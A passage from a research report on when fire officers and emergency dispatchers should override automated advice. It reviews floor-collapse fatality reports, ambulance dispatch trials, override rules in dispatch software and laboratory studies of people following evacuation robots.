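In other cases the crew noticed nothing wrong because there were few signs of trouble. NIOSH's *Career Engineer Dies and Fire Fighter Injured After Falling Through Floor* (2007) describes a house fire in Wisconsin in August 2006. One crew was trying to reach a suspected basement fire when the commander sent two other firefighters to search the floor above it. One of the two had more than 17 years of experience and the other had more than ten.

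The two firefighters could see almost nothing, but they felt little heat. They tapped the tiled floor to test its strength, crawled one step and heard a loud crack. The floor gave way and both fell into the basement, where one of them died.

The tiles sat on about 7.5 centimetres of concrete, laid for underfloor heating over light wooden trusses. The basement had no ceiling to protect the trusses from the fire. Concrete like this can make a floor seem solid when someone taps it, even if the wood below is weak, and it can trap heat underneath. NIOSH warns that light trusses may collapse in less than ten minutes in a fully developed fire.

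The absence of heat was therefore almost worthless as evidence. In the earlier hallway calculation, not feeling heat lowered *p*, the probability that the order was wrong. Above an insulated floor, the officer would feel little heat whether the order was right or wrong, so *p* should hardly change.

Another officer had walked round the house and seen better evidence, a vent near the ground pushing out black smoke with burning particles in it. NIOSH recommends using a thermal camera at this stage, and one could have shown roughly where the fire was. NIST found in its own burns that pointing a camera at the floor from indoors is less reliable.

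Even skilled firefighters could not have told from the conditions in the room what was under the tiles, and a system would have needed the construction details of the house to assess how weak the floor was. NIOSH advises departments to inspect large houses in advance and, if possible, put the details in the dispatcher's computer. If the department had done this, even simple software could have warned the commander about the floor before the two went in.

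The commander at the 2023 fire faced a similar problem from outside. He walked round the house soon after he arrived and reported that it had a basement with its own door at the back. When he looked through a window and a sliding door, the basement was blacked out and he saw no flames. Nobody investigated it further. FSRI's burns show that a fire short of air can be very hot without visible flames, so the lack of flames should not have reassured anyone. An automated system might have done no better, because the home's alarm company had reported smoke detectors sounding in the main hall and on the second floor, which would have pointed a program to the floors above the basement.

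Similar accidents still happen. Josh Laird, a battalion chief in Frederick County, Maryland, died in 2021 after falling into the basement of a house of about 500 square metres, according to Firehouse's *NIOSH Makes Recommendations after Frederick County, MD, Battalion Chief Killed at Fire* (2025). NVFC's *NIOSH Releases Investigation Report on Floor Collapse in Abandoned Residential Structure Fire* (2026) announced a report on four firefighters injured in Kansas. FireRescue1 reports that they were in a vacant house when part of the living room floor collapsed. A vacant house has no residents to report smoke in the basement and may have no working detectors.

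### What the interviews and death reports leave out

Investigators already know where the fire was when they look for the clues that pointed to it. Howard County concluded that the crews "should have known" the fire was in the basement, but the crews had received those clues one at a time, in smoke, and had also seen flames on another floor. The physical evidence may also be gone when investigators arrive. The house in the 2023 fire had been demolished before NIOSH's investigators reached the site, so they had to work from photographs, recordings and witnesses' memories.

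A bigger problem is that these investigations start from a death or a serious injury, so they leave out crews that searched above a basement fire and came out unharmed. The reports can show that a cue was present before a collapse, but not how often crews met the same cue and were safe, and the probability calculation needs both figures.

NIOSH's programme investigates firefighter deaths, so its reports also leave out cases where a crew abandons a safe hallway and a child upstairs dies but no firefighter does. Software trained on these reports would have examples of the harm caused by staying too long, but none of the harm caused by leaving too soon.

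Klein's interviews have the opposite bias. Only officers who had survived could take part, and the interviewers marked just 5 of the 32 incidents as including a disappointing outcome. An officer who had once evacuated a safe building because of a sixth sense would have had little reason to choose that incident. Captain L's case shows that such a feeling can be right, but it doesn't show how often it is.

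### Which judgements deserve weight

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his research on errors of judgement, give two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must have cues that regularly go with particular outcomes, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt and clear feedback. An expert's confidence is not enough, because people can feel just as sure when neither condition holds.

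Judging whether water is reaching the fire meets both conditions fairly well. Smoke and heat usually change within a minute, and officers see this at fire after fire. If an officer says the water isn't working, a system should contradict that only with strong evidence.

Officers can judge the time left before flashover less reliably than they used to, because modern furniture burns much faster than the furniture of a few decades ago and the change is not obvious from the street. The cues may still be regular, but an officer who learned timing from older fires could be confident and wrong by several minutes. A forecast deserves more weight here if tests have shown that the model works in that kind of room.

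Judging the strength of a floor meets neither condition well. The construction is hidden, and firefighters get almost no feedback until a floor fails. Someone who has crossed fifty weakened floors without falling doesn't know how close any of them came to collapse. An officer's feeling that a floor is safe should therefore not override a warning based on building records or a fire below. The feel of a roof may be a little more reliable. The commander in Klein's plastics factory case could tell that a roof was dangerously spongy, though inexperienced firefighters may find that all roofs feel spongy.

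An officer's sense that something is wrong can deserve weight even when the officer can't explain it, because someone who has been to hundreds of house fires has had plenty of practice at recognising a normal one. This doesn't apply to unfamiliar incidents, such as the pumping station fire, where the officers had no normal incident to compare it with. Experience also doesn't make the officer's explanation reliable, because several causes can produce the same heat.

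For the officer in the opening example, heat that keeps rising after the hose team reports water on the fire is a much better reason to override the system than heat alone, because it breaks a pattern the officer has seen many times.

Deciding whether to override a system is a separate skill, and officers currently have no way to learn it from experience. If a crew leaves and nobody is hurt, the officer doesn't find out whether staying would have been safe. Departments could provide some of this feedback by checking, after a fire, what was behind the doorway or under the floor that had worried the crew, and telling the crew what they found, including when it had left for no good reason.

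## Trials and override records from emergency dispatch centres

Dispatchers get feedback on their decisions that fire officers lack. Software proposes a priority for a call, the dispatcher accepts or overrides it, and an ambulance crew soon finds out how ill the patient is. Researchers have used this feedback in two randomised trials and several studies of call records. All of them concern medical calls, so they test how people work with a machine's advice, but not at a fire.

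### Which patient gets the next ambulance

The Swedish MADLAD trial comes closest to testing a system that assigns crews. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied two dispatch centres when waiting patients outnumbered available ambulances. Nurses had already decided that none of these patients needed an ambulance with lights and sirens.

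When an ambulance came free, the dispatcher ticked the waiting patients on the screen and pressed a button. A server then randomly chose whether to show a model's advice. If it did, a mark appeared beside the patient with the highest risk score. The dispatcher talked to the nurses who had taken the calls and sent the ambulance to the patient they thought needed it most.

The model based its scores on the nurses' recorded answers, the words in their notes, the patient's age and sex, and the time and place of the call. It was trained on earlier calls to predict which patients would have abnormal signs when the ambulance arrived, need treatment from the crew, go to hospital under lights and sirens, or later be admitted or die.

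Spangler and colleagues judged the choices using the National Early Warning Score, which combines vital signs such as pulse, temperature and consciousness. They counted a choice as correct if the patient who got the first ambulance turned out to have the highest score or to tie for it. In 1,245 situations, dispatchers chose correctly 68.3% of the time with the advice and 62.5% of the time without it. Random choices would have been correct 55.7% of the time. The advice nearly doubled the dispatchers' margin over chance, from 6.8 to 12.6 percentage points, but it was still small.

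The odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct choice in the two groups, was 1.28, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.63. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, so the result is only just statistically significant. The researchers filled in missing vital signs with randomly generated estimates, and they warn that changing the random generator's starting number alone can make the result non-significant.

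The researchers had planned to include 1,500 situations but stopped early because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. Stopping for a thesis deadline is less worrying than stopping because of a promising early result, but the smaller sample made the estimate less precise.

The two groups were also uneven, with 660 situations in the group with advice and 585 in the other. Spangler and colleagues suspect that some dispatchers pressed the button again when the server withheld the advice. If so, these dispatchers wanted the model's advice, which may partly explain why they followed it so often.

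### When dispatchers went against the model

Dispatchers who saw the advice sent the ambulance to the patient the model recommended 80.9% of the time. Those who didn't see it chose the same patient 54.0% of the time, which suggests that much of the agreement would have happened without the advice. The advice changed the decision in roughly 27% of situations.

Spangler and colleagues estimated that if dispatchers had always followed the model, they would have chosen correctly 72.2% of the time instead of 68.3%. This 3.9-point difference comes entirely from the 19.1% of situations in which they overrode the model, where its choice would have been correct about 20 percentage points more often than theirs.

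The original plan did not include this estimate, and it may favour the model. When a dispatcher overrode the advice, the patient the model recommended waited longer before a crew took measurements, and could have become more ill in the meantime. The dispatcher may also have had a good reason that the warning score doesn't include, such as severe pain.

The screen also showed the model's confidence, with a red mark for high and an orange one for low. The model's choice was correct 78.5% of the time when confidence was high and 67.4% when it was low. But dispatchers followed it almost equally often in both cases (81.7% and 80.3%). It is unclear from the trial why. Red and orange may have looked too similar, or dispatchers may have taken red to mean a sicker patient.

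Almost all the harm came from overriding high-confidence recommendations. If dispatchers had followed all of these and kept their other decisions the same, they would have been correct 71.8% of the time, nearly as often as if they had followed every recommendation. A centre could therefore have let staff override low-confidence recommendations with very little loss of accuracy. This suggests that a coloured mark on a fire display may not be enough for officers to know when to doubt a forecast.

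The trial found no clear change in how often dispatchers followed the model as they gained practice over almost four years, and those working without advice did not get better at choosing.

The trial left out the cases in which dispatchers had the best reasons to override. Before pressing the button, they had to exclude any case where something at the scene affected the decision, such as a patient lying outdoors who might get dangerously cold or one who already had healthcare staff with them. They also excluded cases where the patients' locations mattered. In the remaining cases, the dispatcher and the model relied on much the same phone calls. The result is therefore evidence against overriding a model when one has little extra information. It is much weaker evidence against an override by an officer who can feel heat that no detector has measured.

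### An alarm that was usually false

An earlier trial in Copenhagen found no clear benefit from a model that recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested software that analysed emergency calls for signs that the patient's heart had stopped. It recalculated the probability every second from what the caller and dispatcher had said so far.

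Once that probability passed a set level, a computer decided at random whether to show the dispatcher an alert. The dispatcher could ignore the alert, but one who accepted it was supposed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor immediately.

Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests with the alert (296 of 318) and 90.5% without it (304 of 336), a difference that could be due to chance (*P* = .15). They took about 1.7 minutes in both groups, even though the alert came about 20 seconds before they recognised the arrest.

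The software detected 85.0% of the cardiac arrests in all 169,049 calls it processed, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. The trial had less room for improvement than these figures suggest, because it included only arrests that had triggered an alert. Dispatchers already recognised nine out of ten of those without help, so even a perfect response to the alerts could have raised recognition by only 9.5 percentage points. Blomberg and colleagues had chosen the trial's size assuming a 10-point difference, so it could easily have missed a benefit of three or four points.

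The alerts were also wrong most of the time. Only 17.8% of them were true, so without any other evidence, the probability *p* that an alert was wrong was 82.2%. Here *F* is the harm of a needless full response and *R* is the harm of missing an arrest. Under the threshold rule for overriding, heeding every alert is right if

*R* / *F* > 0.822 / 0.178 ≈ 4.6.

A missed cardiac arrest would have to be more than about 4.6 times as bad as a needless full response. Many people would accept that, since a patient can die if an arrest is missed, while a needless response usually wastes a journey. However, another patient may need the vehicle at the same time.

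But dispatchers also have evidence from listening to the caller. Across both groups, if dispatchers had heeded every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more needless full responses, or about 28 for each extra arrest. For the other 2,764 false alerts, they had already sent a full response. When the dispatcher had not suspected an arrest, about 3% of alerts were correct.

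Following those alerts would be justified only if a missed arrest were at least about 28 times as bad as a needless response. The true figure is somewhat lower, because following them would also have brought faster help in the arrests that dispatchers recognised later. A service might still accept that ratio. Following the alerts would have increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%. The dispatchers' doubts were useful evidence, even though the software detected more arrests than they did.

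Blomberg and colleagues later thought that they should have trained the dispatchers more. Hildt (2025) points out in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* that nobody has studied why the dispatchers ignored the alerts, but suggests that they may not have trusted software that gave no reasons, and that the many false alerts may have contributed. A dispatcher who has seen four false alerts for every true one has good reason to listen to the caller instead.

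### Software that allows overrides in one direction

Dispatchers have worked with simpler software for decades. Many centres use the Medical Priority Dispatch System, a set of scripted questions whose answers lead to a code at one of six levels. The top four, in rising order, are BRAVO, CHARLIE, DELTA and ECHO. The ProQA program shows in green the code that fits the answers, and in yellow any higher levels the call-taker may choose.

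Call-takers can override the software only to raise the response level. Braunschweiger's *Green vs. Yellow* describes a patient with a mild headache, which the software would put at the low ALPHA level. If the patient adds that such headaches quickly make him lose consciousness, the call needs a CHARLIE response, but the software's questions don't capture this. The call-taker can raise the level and should record the reason. The final digit of the code then becomes zero, so reviewers can find every override.

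The rule exists because lowering the response wrongly could leave a dying patient waiting, while raising it unnecessarily ties up a vehicle. Call-takers also can't see the patient. In *Does The MPDS Over-Triage?*, Scott and Clawson (2026) defend a protocol that sometimes sends more help than the patient turns out to need, arguing that sending too little is worse.

Many centres don't allow even upward overrides. When Braunschweiger asks dispatchers in his training classes whether their agency permits them, they invariably say no. The agencies often say they adopted the software to take subjective judgement out of the decision. Braunschweiger thinks they should allow overrides under specific guidelines, because the protocol is based on probabilities and unusual cases occur.

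Each local agency, not the software, decides which vehicles to send for each code. *Medical Priority Dispatch Minimum Response Assignments for Emergency Medical Dispatch (EMD) Categories* (2025), a policy of the Californian agency ICEMA, requires dispatch centres to follow the response levels it lists. If a centre also forbids overrides, its dispatchers must send the response listed for whatever code the software gives.

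### The London records

Supporters of a ban can point to a 2007 study of one year of calls to the London Ambulance Service. Jeff Clawson and colleagues took the calls that the software had rated CHARLIE and compared those that dispatchers left at that rating with those they raised to DELTA. If the dispatchers could recognise serious cases that the software had missed, the calls they raised should have had worse outcomes than the calls they left at CHARLIE.

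Clawson and colleagues found no such difference in cardiac arrests or in how often crews rushed the patient to hospital. They concluded that the results contradict the belief that dispatchers can tell when a patient needs more than the protocol indicates. In HMP Global Learning Network's *Dispatchers vs. MPDS; Unusual DNR Orders; 'Vertical' Response Times* (2007), Angelo Salvucci, medical director of two Californian ambulance agencies, called the study good evidence for structured protocols.

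The numbers don't support such a firm conclusion. For emergency transport to hospital, the odds ratio was 0.89, with a confidence interval from 0.34 to 2.33. The odds for patients whose calls dispatchers raised could therefore have been anywhere from about a third to more than twice those of the comparison group. For cardiac arrest, the interval ran from 0 to 41. A comparison of calls raised from DELTA to ECHO was just as inconclusive. The study didn't establish whether dispatchers' overrides were useful. Clawson also created the protocol, so he had an interest in the result.

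An override in the records may not reflect anyone's judgement, either. London Ambulance Service's *Control Services* (2017) tells call-takers to enter "unknown" for every question and then use the "Delta Override" when someone contacts them by text message. These instructions are ten years newer than the study, so they can't explain its results. But they show why a fire department should log the reason for each override. Otherwise a reviewer couldn't tell whether an officer acted on a hunch or followed a standing rule for missing information.

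### Overrides in both directions

In the Netherlands, nurses who answer calls to out-of-hours doctors' services can lower the software's rating as well as raise it. They often consult a doctor first. Two studies compared the software's ratings and the final ratings with the patients' later diagnoses.

Erkelens, Rutten and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy of telephone triage in patients suspected of transient ischaemic attack*, examined 1,269 calls about possible strokes, including those whose symptoms soon disappear. Spek, Venekamp and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of urgency allocation in patients with shortness of breath*, examined 1,833 calls about breathlessness.

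| | Possible stroke | Breathlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings overridden | 43% | 30% |
| Raised / lowered | 364 / 177 | 228 / 325 |
| Serious cases rated urgent enough, software | 72% | 56% |
| Serious cases rated urgent enough, after overrides | 86% | 54% |
| Other cases given a low rating, software | 48% | 61% |
| Other cases given a low rating, after overrides | 40% | 65% |

In the stroke calls, the overrides gave an urgent enough rating to about 97 additional seriously ill patients and an unnecessarily urgent one to about 46 others. The overrides did less harm than following the software would have, unless a needless urgent response was more than twice as bad as a delay for someone with a stroke or another life-threatening condition.

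In the breathlessness calls, the overrides avoided about 63 needless urgent ratings, but five fewer seriously ill patients were rated urgent. Following the software would have been better only if missing a serious case was more than about 13 times as bad as a needless urgent response. That ratio is very uncertain, because a difference of five patients could easily be due to chance.

The software and type of staff were the same in both studies, but nurses mostly raised the ratings for possible strokes and mostly lowered them for breathlessness. A single figure for how well people override the software would hide this difference.

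In the stroke study, the nurses' final rating was unclear in about a fifth of the calls, so three doctors who didn't know the diagnosis worked it out from the recordings. A doctor also took part in about half of the calls in each study, so the results don't show how well nurses would do alone. A fire officer in a burning hallway can't get a second opinion from a supervisor as easily as the nurses could from a doctor.

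Ambulance services face a similar question when they send specialist teams. Fell and Corrie (2022), in *Use of specialist paramedic dispatch in emergency ambulance control*, found that the literature discourages sending such teams based on software codes alone and favours involving clinicians in the decision.

### Few other tests of dispatch software

Good evidence on dispatch has long been scarce. The systematic review *The accuracy of medical dispatch* rated the evidence on dispatch systems' accuracy as "very low to low". Newer models have done little to change this. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, searched for studies published between January 2021 and August 2026 and found 18, of which only the Swedish and Copenhagen trials were randomised.

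Eleven of the other studies each developed a model and tested it on past data from the same source. None tested its model on data from another source or checked whether the predicted probabilities were accurate. A model could do well in these tests and still mislead dispatchers in another city, much as P-Flash did well on simulated fires but missed the bedroom flashovers.

Some but not all of these models did better than the staff. One was right in 60.8% of cases, compared with 47.6% for call-centre specialists, but it set the priority too low slightly more often (8.1% of cases compared with 6.7%).

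Lee and colleagues also summarise a later study of the Copenhagen software's errors. The software often missed cardiac arrests when callers described the symptoms misleadingly, said the patient was breathing normally or had trouble with the language. A dispatcher who knew this could give less weight to the absence of an alert in those calls. Fire officers would need a similar list of the conditions in which their own system tends to fail.

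The review rates MADLAD at high risk of bias and the Copenhagen trial as raising some concerns. A single reviewer made these ratings, and they were added only after other scientists had commented on the draft. However, they fit the uneven groups in MADLAD and the thousands of calls that Blomberg and colleagues excluded after randomisation.

Lee and colleagues recommend that dispatchers keep the final decision and that centres record every override. No trial has tested this recommendation. Dispatchers in both randomised trials could override the advice, so the figures for full compliance are estimates of what would have happened under a stricter rule. Those estimates don't account for the possibility that dispatchers might pay less attention to the calls if centres forbade overrides.

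### From the dispatch desk to the fireground

MADLAD is most relevant to a commander outside the building deciding which of two requests gets the next engine. If the commander and the system have the same reports, the trial gives some reason to follow the system, especially when it is confident and tests have shown that its confidence is a reliable guide to its accuracy. The trial is less relevant to the officer in the hallway, because a Swedish dispatcher who knew of something like the heat at the doorway would have had to remove the case from the trial before asking for advice.

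Fire departments could adopt the same order. A commander would first consider whether anything at the scene should decide the matter, and only then look at the recommendation. The commander would then be less likely to overlook a fact that the system doesn't have.

Fire crews also have much less time than dispatchers. In MADLAD, the median time from pressing the button to sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with the advice and 202 seconds without it. Even 96 seconds would use nearly all of the average 100 seconds that crews had in the smaller house in Kerber's burns.

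A wrong choice in MADLAD made a low-priority patient wait longer, in a system where the median wait for an ambulance to be sent was already about 45 minutes. A fire crew that goes down the wrong hallway uses up air and strength, and may not be able to get back. A dispatcher can usually send another ambulance, but an exhausted crew can't simply take the task it turned down ten minutes earlier.

If a fire system's evacuation alarms were correct only 17.8% of the time, like the Copenhagen alarms, each would have about an 82% chance of being wrong. In the nearly empty house from the earlier example, the officer should override an order to leave only if it is more than 90% likely to be wrong, so the crew should leave. If there is an even chance that a living child is within reach, the threshold drops to 64%, and the alarm alone isn't enough reason to abandon the search.

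If the officer has also looked for signs of danger and found none, the alarm is even less likely to be true. In Copenhagen, the probability that an alarm was true fell to about 3% when dispatchers hadn't suspected a cardiac arrest. At 3%, the crew should stay even in the nearly empty house. But this assumes that fire officers recognise false alarms as well as those dispatchers did, which nobody has measured. Officers above an insulated floor may find no signs of danger just before it collapses.

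The upward-only rule would suit requests for more help. A department could let officers call for more crews than the system proposes, but not fewer, and review the requests afterwards, because too many would leave other areas without cover, as sending unnecessary ambulances does. The rule wouldn't work for deciding whether to stay or leave, because neither is always safer. If officers could override the system only to leave, an officer who knew where the child was could not overrule an unnecessary order to abandon her.

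A fire department could also copy the design of the Swedish trial for decisions that put nobody in immediate danger, such as which engines should cover empty stations during a large fire. The software would show its advice for a random half of these decisions, and the department would compare how long the next callers in each area waited with and without the advice. For each override, the department could use the call records to estimate whether the engine would have been more useful where the system recommended sending it. This would give officers some of the feedback on their overrides that they can't get at the fire itself.

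## Laboratory experiments on following and resisting machine advice

Laboratory researchers can make a machine fail on purpose and see who notices, which a dispatch centre can't safely do. Most of their participants are students or people paid to take part online, and the danger is staged. The experiments still show how some people behave when a machine gives doubtful advice in an apparent emergency.

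### Missing a danger and obeying a wrong order

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or the absence of an alarm, instead of checking. It leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a danger because the machine raised no alarm. The officer in the hallway would make this error by relying on the message that temperatures were steady and walking past the doorway without checking it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine despite good evidence against it.

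People are biased toward a machine when they give its advice more weight than its record justifies, or when they stop checking for themselves. Following advice that turns out to be wrong doesn't prove bias, because *p* may have been below the override threshold.

In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied people performing a simulated flight task. People with a reliable but imperfect monitoring aid did worse at monitoring than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to announce, and they followed its wrong recommendations even though accurate instruments contradicted them.

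An automated aid can make a commander's performance worse if the commander stops checking for dangers. Suppose, as an invented example, that a commander working alone would notice 80 of 100 dangers, and a system flags 70 of the 100. If the commander keeps checking as carefully as before, and the system's misses are unrelated to the commander's, only 6 dangers escape both. If the commander stops checking, 30 go unnoticed, compared with 20 without the system. If the system flagged 90, a commander who stopped checking would miss 10, which is fewer than when working alone but five times the 2 that a commander who kept checking would miss.

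### The robot in the burning office

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, staged a fire to test whether people would follow a robot they had reason to doubt. The volunteers did not know what the study was about. Each followed a brightly coloured robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", to a conference room, then filled in a survey and read a magazine article there (Georgia Tech Research Institute, *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?*, 2016).

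While the door was closed, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red LEDs and pointing with white arms to an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different doorway marked with exit signs.

The main experiment had 26 participants. For 13 of them, the robot had driven efficiently to the conference room. For the other 13, a hidden researcher had steered it into the wrong room and round in circles a few minutes before the emergency. All 26 followed it during the emergency.

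The researchers then tested 16 more people under harsher conditions. They told some that the robot had broken down, and had it direct others towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Robinette told R&D World that, of the 42 participants across both groups, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. Since everyone in the main experiment followed the robot, the five who did not must have been among these 16. Even when the robot pointed to the dark room, most participants did not leave the way they had come in.

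All 13 participants followed a robot that had got lost, but this result is not conclusive. Even if one person in five would refuse, 13 people in a row would still follow it about 5% of the time. Following the robot was also not clearly a mistake for most participants, because it pointed to an exit and smoke filled the hallway they had come in through. In real fires, people sometimes ignore a nearby emergency exit and head for a familiar entrance, so a robot that pointed elsewhere could save them. Only the dark room tested a plainly bad instruction, and only six people faced it, according to Wagner's slides in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*.

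Wagner, one of the researchers, reports that participants concentrated on the robot and that few of them noticed the exit sign. Some may therefore never have weighed one against the other. If so, the robot's instruction also kept them from looking for evidence that it was wrong. A fire officer watching a screen for the next task could miss a sagging ceiling in the same way.

Participants also rated the emergency low for realism. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists the researchers' other explanations: participants may have known they were safe, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to finish the experiment.

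A later experiment by Booth and colleagues avoids some of these doubts because the students didn't know they were taking part. A robot asked them to let it through a secure door, shortly after they had received a security warning. According to Wagner's summary, 80% opened the door when the robot had an excuse. Fifteen students said afterwards that they had considered whether it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in anyway, so inattention can't explain what those 13 did.

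### People who stopped following

People were much less forgiving on a computer screen. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) had online participants find their way out of a virtual maze twice and let them choose each time whether to use a robot guide. One version of the robot went straight to the exit in under 30 seconds. Another wandered for about 90 seconds before finding it, and a third led people to a corner with no exit and stopped.

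The share of participants who said they trusted the robot fell by 53% when it performed badly. Those who said they trusted it were much more likely to use it. Participants were right to abandon a bad guide in this game, because the robot always performed the same way in the second round as in the first.

People could respond this way only if they realised that the robot had failed. The researchers dropped other kinds of failure after pilot studies because participants didn't recognise them. Some people would follow the robot for more than 15 minutes while it searched everywhere except where the exit was, and they did not understand that it was stuck when it kept driving into a wall. An officer has the same difficulty with a screen that keeps showing a failed detector's last reading, because nothing on the screen looks like an error.

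In another simulation, a crowd ran toward one exit while a robot pointed to another that was equally far away. The robot had earlier led participants in a figure of eight round a set of office cubicles. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) report in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* that 78% of participants followed the crowd and 12% followed the robot. A firefighter might similarly follow the rest of the crew rather than a message from the command post.

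The researchers suspect that the smoke and time pressure made the physical robot seem like an authority figure. That is plausible, but the physical and virtual experiments differed in many other ways, including how they recruited people and what mistakes the robot made. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes an attempt to create a more threatening simulation, partly because realistic emergencies are difficult to stage. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, used a physical robot again, with 14 participants, but used the video mainly to predict how evacuees move.

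A trained officer might resemble the people in the maze more than those in the office, because smoke and alarms are familiar at work. But the officer is also used to obeying radio instructions and has more to attend to than a volunteer reading a magazine. The robot experiments can't show which matters more.

### Experiments with emergency workers and pilots

A search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that gave firefighters machine advice under time pressure. The closest work on fire operations comes from Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues at NASA. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* describes a test of an assistant for people supervising drones at a wildfire. Ten certified drone pilots each managed four simulated drones mapping the fire and the bulldozer lines around it.

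During each 15-minute trial, either one drone's battery began to drain too fast or the weather worsened for all of them. In half the trials, the assistant showed a mission risk score from 0 to 100. Once the score reached 50, it recommended a response, such as landing every drone, and selected it on the screen. The pilot could accept it, change it or type "why".

The assistant did not significantly change the pilots' performance, workload, awareness of the situation or trust, although there were signs that they preferred having it. With ten participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The pilots also reported a low workload even without the assistant, which left little to reduce. Its recommendations were scripted to suit the problem, so the study tested useful advice and provides little evidence about resisting bad advice.

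*Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024) examined how people come to trust two robots they have just met, including when one stops communicating. Only two of the 22 participants were emergency workers. The other 20 were members of the public invited to a robotics experiment lasting 35 to 40 minutes. A fire crew would use its system for years, so officers could learn its faults but might also stop checking it.

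Some experiments on human-AI teams don't include an AI. Hughes and Habli found 57 papers with experiments for their review and excluded four because no AI took part. In Robinette's simulated office fire, a person was driving the robot.

### When a person and an AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested the common assumption that adding human judgement to a machine's can only help. It is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. It compared how the two did together with how the better of them did alone.

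On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant loss. The AI may still have helped people, because a pair can do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. This seems to have happened with the Swedish dispatchers in the MADLAD trial.

Combinations of people and AI tended to succeed where the people were better at the task than the AI, and to fail where they were worse. In *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, Clark (2024) gives the example of detecting fake reviews, where the AI alone was right 73% of the time and giving people the final say made the results worse. Someone who is worse at a task than the machine is often also bad at spotting its mistakes. MIT Sloan adds that combinations did better at creating content, but creating content is not much like choosing a crew's next task.

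For fire departments, the finding supports the triage rule from research on learning to defer, which assigns each kind of decision to the officer or the system, whichever is better at it. The officer might be better at judging whether water is reaching the fire, while a system with good information might be better at detecting a weak floor.

The experiments in the meta-analysis date from January 2020 to June 2023, so they provide little evidence about newer AI models. With better models, giving a person the final say may reduce accuracy in more decisions. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to the meta-analysis, argues that people need opportunities to learn to adapt how they work with an AI. It calls for experiments that include such opportunities and test their effect. If the paper is right, the average loss may be partly due to how briefly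 people had used the systems.

### A game that removed bad choices

In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), people working with an AI outperformed the AI alone, even though the AI was much better than people alone. The experiment had 1,600 online participants play 16,000 rounds of a wildfire game, set in a forest of 100 tiles arranged in a grid. On each turn, the player put out one burning tile, while the other burning tiles could spread fire to their neighbours. The score was the number of healthy tiles left when the fire was out.

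Before each turn, an AI agent rated every burning tile by how well the rest of the game should go if the player put that tile out. The system rescaled the ratings to run from 0 for the worst tile to 1 for the best. The player could select only the best tile and any others rated within a margin, ε, of it. The rest faded on the screen.

Suppose four tiles are burning, with ratings of 1, 0.95, 0.7 and 0. With ε at 0.1, the player can choose between the first two. With ε at 0, only the AI's favourite remains, and with ε at 1, the player can choose any tile. (The real system also gave every tile except the best a small random boost. This made results change smoothly with ε, so an algorithm could find the best margin with fewer games.)

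The best margin was about 0.1. At that setting, participants did 29.65% better than people playing without help and 2.31% better than the AI alone. The measure is approximately the number of tiles lost, so players with the system lost roughly 30% fewer tiles than those without it. The system prevented players from making the worst moves, but they could still improve on the AI when it rated several moves almost equally.

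The gain over the AI is small and may be slightly overstated, because the researchers picked the best margin from the same games they used to measure it. They call the game a "toy" and say it may not represent real tasks. The player and the AI also saw the same board, so the experiment didn't test the officer's strongest reason to override, which is knowing something the system doesn't.

If the system removes the right action, the person can't choose it, however good their reasons. For example, the hallway system might rate "continue the search" at 1, "close the door and wait" at 0.95 and "leave" at 0.2, because both bedroom detectors are steady. With a margin of 0.1, it removes "leave" from the list. The officer may feel heat from the doorway and put the probability of an error at 57%, as in the earlier calculation, but can no longer choose "leave" through the system.

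Straitouri and colleagues say that their method should do at least as well on average as either the person or the AI, because the margin can be set anywhere from full human control to none. But a good average over thousands of games doesn't protect a crew when the list is wrong. They acknowledge that the method would need to be extended to account for safety in high-stakes uses. One option is to always list certain actions, such as leaving, calling a mayday and asking for help, whatever their rating. Nobody has tested how much of the gain would remain with this change. The method looks safer for decisions such as which engine should cover an empty station.

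### Which remedies changed behaviour

In Nayyar's simulation, explanations mostly made people more likely to follow the robot, although designers often propose them as a remedy for automation bias. After the alarm, the robot showed a different message to each of four groups of about 60 people. The group that saw no message came from an earlier experiment.

| Robot's message | Followed the robot |
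|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| A request to follow it | 22% |
| The same request, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The same request, because it is an emergency robot | 32% |
| The same request, because it knows the closest exit | 44% |

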